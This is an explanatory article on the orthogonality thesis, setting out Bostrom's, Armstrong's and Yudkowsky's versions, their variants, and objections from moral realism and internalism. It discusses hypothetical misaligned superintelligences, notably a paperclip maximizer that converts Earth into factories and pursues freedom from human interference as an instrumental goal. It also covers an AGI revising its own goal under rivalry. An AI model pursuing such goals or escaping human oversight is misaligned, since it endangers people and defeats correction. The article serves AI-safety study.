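# The orthogonality thesis: its strong and weak forms and their caveats

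## What does the orthogonality thesis say?

The orthogonality thesis is the claim, in the philosophy of artificial intelligence, that an agent's intelligence and its goals can vary independently. According to the thesis, an agent can be extremely good at getting what it aims for while aiming for almost anything, from the welfare of humanity to an exact count of the sand grains on a beach. An agent here is anything that selects actions in pursuit of a goal, including people, animals and some computer programs. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the thesis its standard wording in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), a paper about what a superintelligence, an artificial mind far more capable than any human one, might do.

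If the orthogonality thesis is true, nobody can infer from a machine's great ability that its aims are good. Many people make that inference when they expect a machine clever enough to outthink us to be wise or kind, or at least to notice that a silly goal is silly. *General Purpose Intelligence* (2013), Stuart Armstrong's defence of the thesis, concludes that we will have to find out an AI's goals directly.

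### Bostrom's wording

Bostrom describes intelligence and final goals as "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary". He means that "more or less any level of intelligence" can, in principle, be combined with "more or less any final goal". Most of these phrases have a narrower meaning here than in conversation.

Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. Calling an agent intelligent in this sense implies nothing about whether its goals are sensible. John Danaher (2014), in *Bostrom on Superintelligence (1)*, compares this with how economists talk about rationality. An economist can call someone perfectly rational even if their great desire is to count all the blades of grass in the world, whereas some philosophers would call the desire itself irrational. Bostrom avoids that dispute by making his claim about intelligence rather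 than rationality. Armstrong thinks even "intelligence" has too many connotations and would prefer "efficiency", meaning an agent's ability to achieve its goals across varied and general situations, regardless of its internal workings.

A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake. An instrumental goal is something an agent pursues because doing so helps achieve a final goal. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2001) made nearly the same distinction, using the terms "supergoal" and "subgoal". In his example, a commuter gets into the car to drive to work, drives to work to do the job, and does the job to make money.

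Yudkowsky also showed how value passes down such a chain. Suppose a mind rates doing A at 23.75 and not doing A at 8.94, a difference of 14.81. An event with an 83 per cent chance of leading to A then inherits 83 per cent of that difference, about 12.29. If A stops being worth doing, the event loses its value too. Instrumental goals therefore change all the time as an agent learns. A mind that wants a wet sponge and believes that fire makes sponges wet will set the sponge on fire. Once it learns that water makes sponges wet and fire doesn't, it will use water, but it will still want a wet sponge. The thesis concerns only final goals. It would be plainly false of instrumental ones, since a more intelligent agent will usually choose better means.

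The standard example of a strange final goal is the paperclip maximizer, a hypothetical AI that aims only to make as many paperclips as possible. Bostrom's *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003) describes how one could arise by accident. Well-meaning programmers make a big mistake in designing the goal system, and the resulting superintelligence turns first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories. (Yudkowsky had mentioned a paperclip-making intelligence on a mailing list a few months earlier.) The machine need not be malicious or stupid. Steel, money, scientific knowledge and freedom from human interference are instrumental goals for it, because each would help it make more paperclips. Bostrom's 2012 paper pairs the orthogonality thesis with the instrumental convergence thesis, the claim that agents with very different final goals will tend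 to pursue many of the same instrumental goals.

### Utility functions and rewards

Economists and AI researchers often write a final goal down as a utility function: a rule that gives each outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. For the paperclip maximizer the number could simply be the count of paperclips. When the agent is unsure what its actions will lead to, it weights each outcome's number by its probability and adds up the results:

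expected utility of an action = sum, over all outcomes, of (probability of the outcome given the action) × (utility of the outcome)

The agent then takes the action with the highest expected total. If it values paperclips, a plan with an even chance of producing 1,000 or none scores 500 and beats a plan that is certain to produce 400.

The formula shows why the thesis strikes many people as obvious. The agent uses its intelligence to model the world, which gives the probabilities, while its goal gives the utilities. Someone could replace "paperclips" with "happy children" in the goal without changing how the agent predicts or searches. Armstrong accepts that the thesis would be trivially true for an AI built this way, with a utility function that its programmers type in. But he points out that humans, neural networks and evolved programs do not work like this. We can sometimes describe their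 behaviour with a utility function after the fact, but they may have no separate part that holds the goal and that an engineer could swap. A defence of the thesis that covered only agents with a replaceable goal would leave out every highly intelligent agent we know of.

Reinforcement learning produces behaviour that nobody has written out in advance. The learner acts, receives a number called a reward, and adjusts to collect more reward in future. Armstrong notes that designers can pair any measurable goal with a reward signal, though a system trained this way may or may not end up pursuing that goal.

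### The qualifications

Bostrom's "more or less" allows for three exceptions that he names. A very unintelligent system may lack the memory for complex goals, an agent may need a certain amount of processing power before a goal can guide its decisions at all, and a mind that can modify itself and urgently wishes to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long. Bostrom considers these weak constraints that don't undermine the main idea. Armstrong calls the thesis false if taken literally, but defends a restricted version. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's later *AGI Ruin* limits the thesis itself to "compact" goals, toward which intelligence can in principle be directed.

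The phrase "in principle" limits the claim more than any of these exceptions. Bostrom explains in a footnote that he means logical possibility. An agent could exist with nearly any combination of intelligence and goal, but giving a superintelligence a chosen goal might still be hard, even for someone who had worked out how to build the intelligent part.

### Two axes

Bostrom asks the reader to imagine a graph with intelligence on one axis and final goals on the other, so that each point pairs a level of intelligence with a goal. "Orthogonal" means at right angles, and one can move along either axis without moving along the other. The thesis is that an agent could exist at almost every point. Someone who denies it might leave most of the high-intelligence end blank, because they think only agents with a few special goals could be that intelligent.

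The graph can mislead in two ways. Goals have no natural order, so their arrangement along the goal axis is arbitrary. More importantly, the graph shows only which agents could exist. Every point on it could represent a possible agent even if all the intelligent agents anyone ever builds or meets fall in one corner.

Armstrong opens his paper with evidence about actual agents. He observes that great scientists have ranged from the humanitarian (Darwin) through the amoral (von Braun) to the vindictive (Newton), which suggests that high intelligence has little effect on ethics. The list is weak support for the thesis because it consists of a few hand-picked cases, all human, and so covers very few of the possible combinations of intelligence and goals.

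Bostrom begins his paper by showing how small a part of the space of possible minds humans occupy, because he wants to correct the habit of picturing any clever mind as a clever person. He compares the philosopher Hannah Arendt with the comedian Benny Hill. Their personalities seem vastly different to us because we measure on a human scale, but their brains have the same layers and types of neuron, and the two are close together among all possible minds. Bostrom also borrows an example from Yudkowsky about pulp magazine covers on which a bug-eyed monster carries off a woman in a torn dress. The artist seems to have treated attractiveness as a property of the woman, without asking whether a giant insect would see it. Even so, the alien is more likely than an AI to have familiar motives. It presumably evolved, and evolved creatures can be expected to care about food, injury, rivals or offspring.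 An artificial mind need not care about any of these for its own sake.

### From Hume to Armstrong

The thesis has an ancestor in Hume's *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), which argued that reason alone never moves anyone to act. In Hume's example, a merchant adds up his accounts with another man because he wants to settle his debt, and arithmetic only gives him the sum. Hume called reason the "slave of the passions". On this view, a desire is unreasonable only if it rests on a false belief or leads the person to choose means that will not achieve the end. Otherwise, Hume saw nothing contrary to reason in preferring "the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of my finger".

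Both of Hume's faults are failures of what Bostrom calls intelligence, the first in modelling the world and the second in planning, and neither is a fault in the final goal. Hume's view therefore fits the thesis closely, but Bostrom's argument does not depend on Hume's theory of motivation, which is still disputed. Bostrom argues that even if some beliefs could motivate an agent on their own, a strong enough standing desire might override them. Armstrong describes the thesis as a narrower relative of Hume's, because it concerns intelligence and final goals rather than reason and morality.

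Yudkowsky's early writing moved the question from human psychology to the design of machines. *Creating Friendly AI* has a long chapter against reading human instincts into AIs, with a punch in the nose as its main example. A human who is punched feels adrenaline and makes a fist without deciding to. Yudkowsky suggests that a young AI might conclude only that it should not stand in that spot next time. Hitting back would be far from obvious to a mind that had never come across the idea, because retaliation is a reflex that served our ancestors, not a part of reasoning itself.

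Yudkowsky (2008) made this a numerical argument in *The Design Space of Minds-In-General*. On the order of two to the trillionth power minds can be specified in a trillion bits or fewer. Each of them is a chance for a claim that all these minds behave in some way to be false, and for a claim that at least one does to be true.

The argument counters the assumption that "AIs" are a single kind of creature with a typical set of wants. It does not show much more than that, because it would work equally well for any property. Yudkowsky's later Arbital page, *Orthogonality Thesis*, concedes that the sheer number of possible minds is just as much an argument for minds that think 2 + 2 = 5, and that to a sceptic it would support only a very weak version of the thesis. One commenter there made the same complaint by pointing out that there are infinitely many integers and still none has two different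 prime factorisations, so a large space can have strict laws.

Bostrom's 2012 paper gave these ideas a name and a short general statement but argued for them only briefly. Armstrong's *General Purpose Intelligence*, published the following year in *Analysis and Metaphysics*, defended them at greater length. In a draft he posted online, Armstrong said he was responding to the instinctive reply that a smart enough AI would work out the right morality and all would be well. He wanted people who hold that view to have to argue for it. He also narrowed what he had to defend. Because anyone can make an agent less efficient, he needed to show only that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goal. He argues this first for idealised agents with unlimited computing power, then for human-level AIs that people might build, and finally for superintelligent ones. He does not regard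 the later steps as proofs. For agents that we could actually build, he concludes only that high intelligence constrains their possible goals extremely little.

### Possible, cheap, likely, trainable

Bostrom's paper goes further than his thesis in places. The thesis concerns logical possibility, but he also writes that an AI that only counts sand grains or calculates digits of pi would be easier to create than one with human-like values. This may well be right, but it is a claim about engineering, and someone could reject it while accepting the thesis.

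Even if a superintelligent paperclip maximizer is possible, it might need more computing power or a more complicated design to match minds that have other goals. It might need neither and still be very unlikely, if evolution and the training methods that companies use hardly ever produce such a mind. And even if capable systems with various odd goals were likely, their developers might have no method for producing one with the goal they had chosen, whether paperclips or human welfare.

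The Arbital commenter who brought up prime factorisations also suspected that people switch between these claims without noticing, defending a version of the thesis that is true but useless and then relying on one that is useful but implausible. One can check this by asking whether each argument shows that a pairing of high intelligence with a given goal is possible, that it would take little extra effort to build, that it is likely, or that someone could train it on purpose.

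## Which different claims go by the name?

Bostrom's thesis is that, for more or less every level of intelligence and more or less every final goal, an agent with both is logically possible. Other writers have changed nearly every part of that claim. Some versions cover fewer goals, some require the agent to be physically possible as well, and some add a condition about the resources the agent needs. Others are about the agents that evolution or a company's training methods tend to produce, rather than the agents that are possible. Nearly all of these claims go by the same name, although a person can consistently accept some and reject others.

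### Which agents could exist

Yudkowsky's page on Arbital uses the name "ultraweak" for the very weak version that a sceptic could still accept, but doesn't formally define it. The context suggests that it means that for every goal, there is some possible mind that has it. This version sets no minimum level of intelligence. The minds that want paperclips might all be weak, hampered by other defects, or enormously complicated to specify. A paperclip collector with the brain of an insect would be enough to make the ultraweak version true of paperclips.

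Yudkowsky's weak form is the claim that, for every level of intelligence and every tractable goal, there is a possible agent at that level that pursues the goal. A goal is tractable if feasible computation can find good actions for it, and Yudkowsky tests this by asking whether we could work out what to do if aliens paid us enough. We could work out how to make paperclips, but not how to make a particular scrambled number, computed from the quantum state of the entire universe, come out as zero as often as possible. We also couldn't work out how to make the number of apples on a table both even and odd. The weak form therefore doesn't cover either of those last two goals. Yudkowsky also excludes goals that specify the agent's reasoning rather than a result, such as making paperclips for some ultimate reason other than valuing paperclips.

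Armstrong's restricted thesis is that "high-intelligence agents can exist having more or less any final goals", provided the goals are of feasible complexity and don't refer intrinsically to the agent's intelligence. The goals need not be achievable. In a footnote, Armstrong says an intelligence could have the goal of disproving modus ponens, the rule that lets us infer Q from P and "if P then Q". He adds that it would quickly realise this amounts to proving classical logic inconsistent, which mathematicians have occasionally attempted. Armstrong's thesis therefore covers an agent that wants the number of apples to be both even and odd. Yudkowsky's does not, because it is about whether an agent can be good at achieving its goal.

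Armstrong's thesis is also only about which combinations of intelligence and goals can exist. He does not claim that an agent's intelligence and goals can change independently over time. A superintelligent paperclip maximizer could exist even if no agent could start out unintelligent, want paperclips, and keep wanting them as it became superintelligent.

"Can exist" can be read in several ways. A mind that needed more computing power than the universe could supply might be logically possible, which is all that Bostrom requires, but it could not physically exist. In the comments on Arbital, the AI researcher Paul Christiano asked whether "arbitrarily powerful" agents were meant to include a very dumb search running on a gigantic computer. He noted that such a search would not suffice if "can exist" means physically, since any physical system probably has limited resources and must use them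 efficiently to be very capable. On this physical reading, the weak form already contains part of the strong form.

For agents that people might build, Armstrong defends a "still weaker thesis" that high intelligence "provides extremely little constraint on what final goals an agent could have", with the same two conditions on goals. This is close to the restricted thesis, which is already limited to "more or less any" goal. The main difference is the effect of discovering another exception. If no intelligent machine could have a goal about events before its own creation, for example, the restricted thesis would need another condition, but the weaker one would still hold as long as such goals were a small share of all goals.

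When Armstrong applies the weaker thesis to superintelligence, he claims only that if we could construct superintelligent AIs at all, there would be extremely little constraint on their goals. Someone who thinks we could never construct one can accept this claim but would learn nothing about machines from it. In the abstract of his earlier draft, Armstrong said he would argue that if humans can build human-level AIs, we can build them "with any goal". The published version weakened this to "an extremely broad spectrum of goals".

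*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a 2022 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, finds the phrase about little constraint ambiguous. It points out that Armstrong probably meant that high intelligence makes few goals impossible, but a reader might take him to mean that an intelligent agent is about as likely to have one goal as another. A commenter replied that anyone who read it the second way did not know what "constraint" means. The commenter has a point about the word, since a die that lands on six 99 times in 100 can still land on any face. But the misreading matters because it turns a claim about what is possible into a claim about what is likely.

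### What the agent costs

Yudkowsky's strong form adds that the agent need not be "twisted or complicated or inefficient". On this view, for every tractable goal, there is a possible agent that can pursue it without thinking any harder than the goal requires.

On Arbital, he explains this with an example in which aliens offer a million dollars' worth of new wealth for every paperclip. People would have no special intellectual difficulty in responding: they would estimate how many paperclips each plan would yield, look for plans with high yields, and remember to grow food in the meantime. According to the strong form, an agent that wants paperclips for their own sake can be at least as good at making them as we, or a superintelligent version of us, would be for pay.

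The strong form could fail even if the weak form holds. For example, a paperclip maximizer might be able to match any other mind but always need twice the computing power, because it had to spend half of its effort on stopping its goal from drifting. Agents at every level of intelligence could still want paperclips, as the weak form requires.

When Yudkowsky asks how tractable a goal is, he counts only the difficulty of finding outward actions that would achieve it. Suppose it were especially hard to keep wanting paperclips, or to design a successor that wanted them, but not hard to do the same for kindness to sentient life. He would count this as evidence against the thesis, and a defender could not dismiss it by calling the paperclip goal intractable. Otherwise, defenders could make the thesis true by definition by counting every such difficulty as part of the goal's intractability.

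The strong form still needs a standard for how much lost efficiency is too much. Yudkowsky suggested to Christiano that a paperclip maximizer should be able to reach, say, 95 per cent of the cognitive efficiency of any other agent with equivalent resources, and about 100 per cent of its technological sophistication. Christiano had assumed a stricter test, in which the maximizer's relative efficiency approaches 100 per cent as systems become more sophisticated, so a maximizer that stayed at 96 per cent would fail.

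### One design for each goal, or one design for all

Beren Millidge's *Orthogonality is expensive* distinguishes orthogonality in design from orthogonality at runtime. Orthogonality in design is the claim that, for any goal, we can construct an AGI (a machine with general intelligence) that optimises for it. Orthogonality at runtime is a property of a single machine that can switch between arbitrary goals while it operates. Orthogonality in design could hold even if no machine had this property.

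A machine with runtime orthogonality might keep its model of the world, its planner and its reward function in separate parts, so that its goal could change while the rest stayed the same. Many learning systems have no such division and learn directly which action to take in each situation. What they learn for one reward may be useless for another. Two such systems trained on different rewards could each excel at their own task but fail at the other's. Design orthogonality would then hold for that pair of goals, but runtime orthogonality would not.

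Millidge argues that runtime flexibility takes a lot of resources, which is compatible with everything Bostrom, Armstrong and Yudkowsky say about possible agents. One reader was confused by the post until they found the distinction between runtime flexibility and the design version of the thesis in a footnote. They complained that they had always considered the design version the core of the thesis, and Millidge agreed to move the distinction into the main text.

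Yudkowsky's forms likewise concern the whole space of designs. He gives the example of AIXI-tl, a theoretical agent that, as formulated, can care only about direct functions of its sensory data, such as a reward signal. Adapting it to care about creating huge diamonds in the outside world would be hard. This doesn't refute the thesis as stated on Arbital, which requires only that some agent could care about diamonds.

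### Which environments allow the pairing

An agent's environment might also make a goal hard to keep. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, noticed that Bostrom's phrase "can freely vary" doesn't settle whether this matters. They distinguish two forms of the thesis by the role the environment plays. The strong form says that for every environment and more or less every pairing of intelligence and final goal, the two are compatible. The weak form says that for more or less every pairing, there is some environment in which they are compatible.

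Miller and colleagues think that whether the thesis holds for an AGI depends on how powerful it is relative to other agents. They accept the full thesis for an AGI that is by far the most powerful agent around. If a few other agents are strong enough to matter, they expect the AGI to modify its goal somewhat to influence how those agents treat it. If it is one of many equally powerful agents and falling slightly behind means death, they expect it to give up almost all of its original goal.

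The paper states that these cases count against only the strong, environment-relative form. The weak form holds if an AGI on its own could keep any goal it started with. Bostrom's thesis is closer to the weak form, since it requires only that the agent be logically possible, not that it survive alongside every kind of other agent. The "violation" in the paper's title therefore refers to a stronger claim than Bostrom's.

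### What a process tends to produce

Imagine 200 agents, of which 100 are capable and 100 are less capable. Each has goal A or goal B:

| | Goal A | Goal B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Capable | 98 | 2 |
| Less capable | 2 | 98 |

All four pairings exist, so every possibility claim about these goals and levels is true. Yet someone who knew only whether an agent was capable could guess its goal and be right about 196 agents out of 200, or 98 per cent. The correlation between capability and goal, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one, is:

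(98 × 98 − 2 × 2) / √(100 × 100 × 100 × 100) = 9,600 / 10,000 = 0.96

A lack of correlation also doesn't show that every pairing of capability and goal is possible. If all 200 agents had goal A, capability and goal would be statistically independent. But no capable agent would have goal B, and perhaps none could.

A likelihood claim is about which pairings of intelligence and goals some process produces, and how often. For example, a species that worked towards its own extinction is possible, but *Informal Safety Guarantees for Simulated Optimizers Through Extrapolation from Partial Simulations* (2024) observes that we should not expect natural selection to produce one.

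The claim also needs to specify how the systems are produced, because its truth can depend on that. One commenter on *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* imagined taking all 2^8,000,000 possible one-megabyte programs and keeping only the intelligent ones. The commenter could believe something like "no statistical relationship" between intelligence and goals across possible intelligent algorithms, but thought it much less likely that an AGI made by human programmers would have a randomly selected goal. Programmers don't pick programs at random, and the post itself notes that most developers want their systems to have motives compatible with human life. If they mostly succeed, capable systems will mostly have such motives, even if no law of nature connects intelligence with kindness.

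The most ambitious likelihood claim is that intelligence and goals are independent, so that knowing how intelligent an agent is tells us almost nothing about what it wants. The word "orthogonal" encourages this reading, because many people who know statistics take it to mean "uncorrelated". *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* reports two small polls run to see how common the reading was. In one, 14 of 16 people chose the option that intelligence and goals have no relationship, or only an extremely weak one. In the other, which was worded differently, 10 of 13 chose options about theoretical possibility. The paper acknowledges that some people in the first poll may have understood "no relationship" as "no strict logical implication", and that an early comment on the second probably put people off the statistical answer. With so few respondents and such different results, the polls mostly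 show how much the wording matters.

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, posted in April 2026, distinguishes "logical orthogonality", the claim that a genius paperclip maximizer exists somewhere among possible minds, from "empirical orthogonality", the claim that arbitrary dumb goals would remain a plausible result of realistic training, self-modification and competition. It concedes the logical version entirely. It rejects the empirical version on the grounds that competition should favour agents that value intelligence itself, and it names evidence that would count against this view, such as agents with rigid, narrow targets routinely beating agents that optimise for intelligence. The logical version can't be tested in the same way, because a single capable paperclip maximizer would prove it, but no number of capable agents with other goals would disprove it.

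*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) conflates the strong and weak forms of the thesis. It dismisses paperclip scenarios as "highly unrealistic" because they assume an "absolute separation" between intelligence and values. It calls this assumption the orthogonality thesis, but in the same sentence defines the thesis more modestly, as the claim that an intelligent agent could in theory pursue any goal. The paper objects that intelligence evolved, so what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. This is a reason to expect evolved minds to have certain values, but it doesn't show that a mind with other values couldn't exist.

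*Contra Nora Belrose on Orthogonality Thesis Being Trivial* replies to Nora Belrose, a critic of the thesis. A commenter there quotes the charge that the thesis is "trivial, false, or unintelligible" and answers that it was always advice not to build a superintelligence with random goals and expect it to converge on good ones as it gets smarter. The advice is sensible, but it depends on there being a real chance that the random goals would stay bad, which is a stronger claim than that a bad superintelligence is possible.

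### What someone could train

The trainability claim concerns developers' control over an agent's goals. Arbital's version, called "value loadability", is that there is at least one humanly feasible way of developing advanced agents that leaves the developers free to choose the utility function. The order of the quantifiers matters here too. Yudkowsky describes one method that works for every goal, while a looser version would allow a different method for each goal. Someone who only wanted to build a benevolent machine would need only a method that worked for benevolence, even if nobody ever learned to train a paperclip maximizer.

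Another claim on the same page, "implementation dependence", is that the methods available to us are varied enough to produce both AIs that share our values and AIs that don't. This requires less control, because it could be true even if nobody could tell in advance which methods would produce which kind of AI.

Whether developers can train a system to have any goal is a separate question from which goals systems are likely to have. If developers could give a system any goal they liked, they might still all choose goal A, and every capable agent would then have it. If they had no control over goals, their systems might end up with many different ones, since accidents and faulty work could just as well make goals more varied. Armstrong uses this second case to correct an inference people sometimes make, that if superintelligent AIs won't have the goals we want, they will all converge on a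 few others.

Millidge's phrase "we can construct" makes design orthogonality sound like a claim about trainability too. The reader who called design orthogonality the core of the thesis presumably meant possible designs, as Yudkowsky does.

### Which claim entails which

In the table, ∀ means "for every" and ∃ means "there exists". The exceptions that each author allows still apply.

| Claim | Quantifier form | What it entails | A case where it holds and another claim fails |
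|---|---|---|---|
| Ultraweak version | ∀ goal ∃ possible mind with it | None of the others | Only stupid minds can want paperclips, so the weak form fails |
| Bostrom's logical possibility | ∀ level ∀ goal ∃ logically possible agent with both | Ultraweak version | The agent would need a computer larger than the universe, so it could not physically exist |
| Armstrong's restricted thesis | ∀ goal of the permitted kind ∃ possible highly intelligent agent with it | His "little constraint" thesis, for possible agents | A capable paperclip maximizer could exist, but no training method could produce one, so trainability fails |
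| Armstrong's "little constraint" thesis | For nearly all permitted goals, high intelligence does not rule the goal out | Ultraweak version, for those goals | One unlisted kind of goal is impossible for intelligent agents, so the restricted thesis needs another exception |
| Weak form | ∀ level ∀ tractable goal ∃ possible agent with both | Ultraweak version, for tractable goals | Paperclip maximizers always need twice the computing power, so the strong form fails |
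| Strong form | ∀ tractable goal ∃ possible agent no more complicated or less efficient than the goal requires | Weak form | Evolution never produces such agents, so independence fails |
| Weak environment-relative form | ∀ pairing ∃ environment that allows it | Logical possibility | Rivals force agents to change their goals in crowded environments, so the strong environment-relative form fails |
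| Strong environment-relative form | ∀ environment ∀ pairing, the two are compatible | Weak environment-relative form | Every pairing is possible everywhere, but some cost more, so Yudkowsky's strong form fails |
| Orthogonality in design | ∀ goal ∃ design that pursues it | Ultraweak version | Each system learns one task and cannot switch, so runtime orthogonality fails |
| Orthogonality at runtime | ∃ design ∀ goal, the design can switch to it | Orthogonality in design | Flexible machines are always slower than specialised ones, so the strong form may fail |
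| Independence, a likelihood claim | In a named process, the chance of each goal is the same at every level | No claim that every pairing is possible | Every agent has goal A and none could have goal B, so the weak form fails |
| Trainability claim | ∃ feasible method ∀ goal, the method can produce a capable agent with it | Possibility, up to the levels that the method can reach | Developers train only their most capable systems to have goal A, so independence fails |

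Trainability is the most practical claim in the table, but it does not entail the strong form, because a method might give a system any goal while producing better planners for some goals than for others. Trainability also does not entail the weak form at every level of intelligence, since a method that worked for machines somewhat cleverer than us might fail for much cleverer ones.

### "Strong" and "weak"

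Authors use the label "strong" for different claims. Yudkowsky's strong form is about whether some goals make an intelligent agent harder to create. Miller and colleagues call their claim strong because it covers every environment. Armstrong uses "the strong Orthogonality thesis" for the fuller possibility claim, which he has just replaced with the claim that high intelligence puts little constraint on an agent's goals. The 2026 post against "strong orthogonality" mainly disputes a claim about likelihood, though its argument that a dumb goal carries a computing penalty also bears on Yudkowsky's strong form.

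Neither Yudkowsky's strong form nor the strong environment-relative form entails the other. Yudkowsky's form could be true and the other false if a paperclip maximizer could be as simple and efficient as any other mind, but would bargain its goal away when it met powerful strangers who would not trust it otherwise. The reverse could hold if a paperclip maximizer could exist in any environment, but only with a larger computer than its rivals needed. Someone who says "strong orthogonality is false" could therefore be rejecting either form.

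### The opposing claims

Armstrong defines two ways of denying his thesis about machines that humans design:

- Incompleteness is the claim that there are large categories of goals that no superintelligence designed by us could have.
- Convergence is the claim that every superintelligence designed by humans would have one of a small set of goals, where "small" means smaller than the range of motivations that humans have now.

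Convergence entails incompleteness, since a small set of goals leaves out large categories, but incompleteness doesn't entail convergence. For example, Christiano considered it possible, though not the most likely outcome, that powerful systems could stably pursue only some tractable goals, perhaps only goals about their own sensory data. This would rule out every goal about the outside world, including human welfare, but leave endlessly many goals about sensory data. Neither of Armstrong's counter-theses contradicts Bostrom's claim about logical possibility, since a mind might be possible even if no human project could ever produce it.

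Disproving convergence does not establish independence either. In the example of the 200 agents, two capable ones have goal B, so not all capable agents have goal A. But we can still infer from an agent's capability that it very probably has goal A.

Jessica Taylor has given names to two further positions:

- Diagonality is the claim that final goals tend to converge to a single point as intelligence increases.
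- Obliqueness is the claim that diagonality and Yudkowsky's strong form are both false, because agents do not divide neatly into beliefs that converge with intelligence and values that are independent of it.

On the oblique view, greater intelligence tends to change what an agent wants without leading all agents to want the same thing.

Arbital also describes "pragmatic inevitability", the claim that almost all humanly feasible methods produce agents that behave as if they were pursuing the same goal, perhaps among others. Yudkowsky thinks that implementation dependence usually defeats arguments for this claim. But it defeats them only if the supposedly inevitable goal determines whether an agent shares our values. For example, nearly every method might produce agents that want to survive, while only some of those agents also care about us.

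Olle Häggström's *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) uses an observation he credits to Armstrong to place several of these positions on one scale. The positions differ in how many final goals an AI could settle on if it can revise its own goal. It could settle on most possible goals if the orthogonality thesis is true, but on only one if a superintelligence would discover the objectively true morality and adopt it. There might also be no such goals, in which case the AI's goal would never settle, or some number in between. With an intermediate number, designers could not give a superintelligence just any lasting goal, but they could try to start it with a goal close enough to a good stable one that it would drift there and stay.

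## Would a highly intelligent agent have to reject some goals?

A common objection to the orthogonality thesis is that anything clever enough to turn the Earth into paperclips would also see that doing so is pointless. If some things really are worth pursuing and others aren't, that is a fact about the world, and a more intelligent agent should be better at discovering facts.

### Moral truths that motivate

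The objection depends on three assumptions. The first is moral realism, the view that some moral truths don't depend on anyone's opinion. The second is that a sufficiently intelligent agent would be able to learn these truths. The third is that learning them would make the agent act on them, whatever it wanted before. Häggström calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order".

Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, cites a 2020 survey of philosophers to show that parts of it are popular. Among specialists in metaethics, the study of what morality is, 65 per cent accepted or leaned towards moral realism. About 41 per cent accepted or leaned towards moral internalism, roughly the view that anyone who sincerely judges an act to be right must be motivated to do it, while 45 per cent favoured externalism, which denies this. If the two views were unrelated, about 27 per cent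 of the specialists would hold both (0.65 × 0.41). Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to be externalists, so the real figure is probably lower.

Defenders of the objection sometimes support the second assumption by comparing morality with mathematics. An AI that took over the world would have to know calculus, which people discover by reasoning rather than observation. If the AI can discover abstract truths by thinking, it seems arbitrary to suppose that it could never discover that suffering is bad. But mistakes in arithmetic eventually lead to contradictions or practical failures, such as a collapsed bridge, while someone who thinks that only paperclips matter can be consistent and build sound bridges. Several very different moral outlooks might each be consistent, in which case removing inconsistencies would not lead every thinker to the same one. A realist can reply that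 reasoning sometimes lets us grasp new truths directly, but would then have to explain why every intelligent mind must have this ability.

The third assumption is easy to overlook. *Against Coercion* (2026) argues that if moral realism is true, an AI that is a genuine moral agent will align with objective values regardless of what its designers want. But the paper also holds that we can praise and blame moral agents only because they can break moral rules. An AI with that ability might break the rules even if it knows them.

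*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) describes asking a language model whether a superintelligent computer with the sole aim of curing cancer as quickly as possible would consider giving every living human tumours to speed up the research. The model said no and gave sensible moral reasons. The paper concludes that we can't assume a superintelligence would have a primitive understanding of morality. That seems right, but the answer doesn't show that understanding morality made the model behave well, because developers also train models to refuse harmful requests.

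In *Meta-ethics and AI*, Lu (2026) separates three capacities an AI would need to have its own ethics: working out moral principles, intending to act on them, and revising them when they prove inconsistent. A machine could be outstanding at working out moral principles but lack any intention to act on them.

### What internalism implies

Dung argues that internalism doesn't guarantee that an agent who knows what is right will want to do it, although it seems to. Dung's example is the amoralist, who might write excellent ethics papers and give good moral advice but feel no motivation to follow it. Internalists usually accept that such people could exist. They deny only that an amoralist who says "killing is wrong" is making a genuine moral judgement. Perhaps the amoralist just means that other people call killing wrong.

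Internalism is compatible with a superintelligence that tells us killing is wrong and then turns everyone into paperclips. It implies that the machine did not sincerely judge killing to be wrong, which, as Dung remarks, is not comforting. Many internalists hold an even weaker view, on which moral judgements motivate only people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, and other motives can still outweigh those judgements.

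The objection therefore needs something stronger than ordinary internalism. On Arbital, Yudkowsky calls this stronger view "universalist moral internalism", the view that what is right must, by definition, motivate every mind that understands it. A commenter on the page explains that ordinary internalism is a claim about the meaning of moral words, namely that calling an act right involves approving of it. This doesn't imply that every intelligent mind will approve of the same acts, so ordinary internalism is compatible with the orthogonality thesis. The commenter recalls that Hume himself was an internalist.

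A moral realist could accept both internalism and the thesis. As Dung's discussion shows, a realist could say that there are moral truths but that a paperclip maximizer never makes genuine judgements about them. The commenter's further claim that anyone who accepts both must be a relativist, a nihilist or a noncognitivist (someone who thinks that moral statements don't express beliefs about facts) is therefore too strong.

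Yudkowsky lists six responses open to someone who believes that what is right must motivate every mind, and who then meets the argument that a paperclip maximizer is possible:

- There is a hidden flaw in the reasoning about the paperclip maximizer.
- The machine isn't really intelligent, even if it can build Dyson spheres (vast structures that collect a star's energy).
- The machine doesn't truly understand what is right, even if it can predict with extreme accuracy what humans will say and think about it.
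- The orthogonality thesis is false, because the machine must have some defect that makes it less capable.
- Nihilism is true, because a true moral argument would have to persuade everyone and none persuades the machine.
- What is right doesn't motivate every mind after all.

Of the six responses, only the hidden flaw and the loss of capability would give us reason to expect that such a machine could not exist or would be less powerful. Anyone who chooses either still has to say what the flaw or defect is. The other four change how we describe the machine, or what we believe about morality, without changing what the machine can do.

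### If Hume was wrong about motivation

If Hume was right that reason alone never moves anyone to act, the objection's third assumption is false. A paperclip maximizer could believe that killing is wrong, just as it believes that steel rusts, without either belief changing what it wants.

Bostrom gives three ways in which the orthogonality thesis could survive even if Hume was wrong:

- An agent's standing desires might override any motivation that its beliefs produce.
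- An agent might be arbitrarily intelligent without acquiring any of the beliefs that motivate on their own.
- An agent might be so alien that it has nothing like human beliefs and desires, and yet be built to pursue any given goal.

Overriding desires are the easiest to imagine, because people have them. A gambler can believe that he ought to save his rent money, feel some motivation from that belief, and bet the money anyway. To rule out an AI like this, one would have to claim that moral beliefs always outweigh every other motive.

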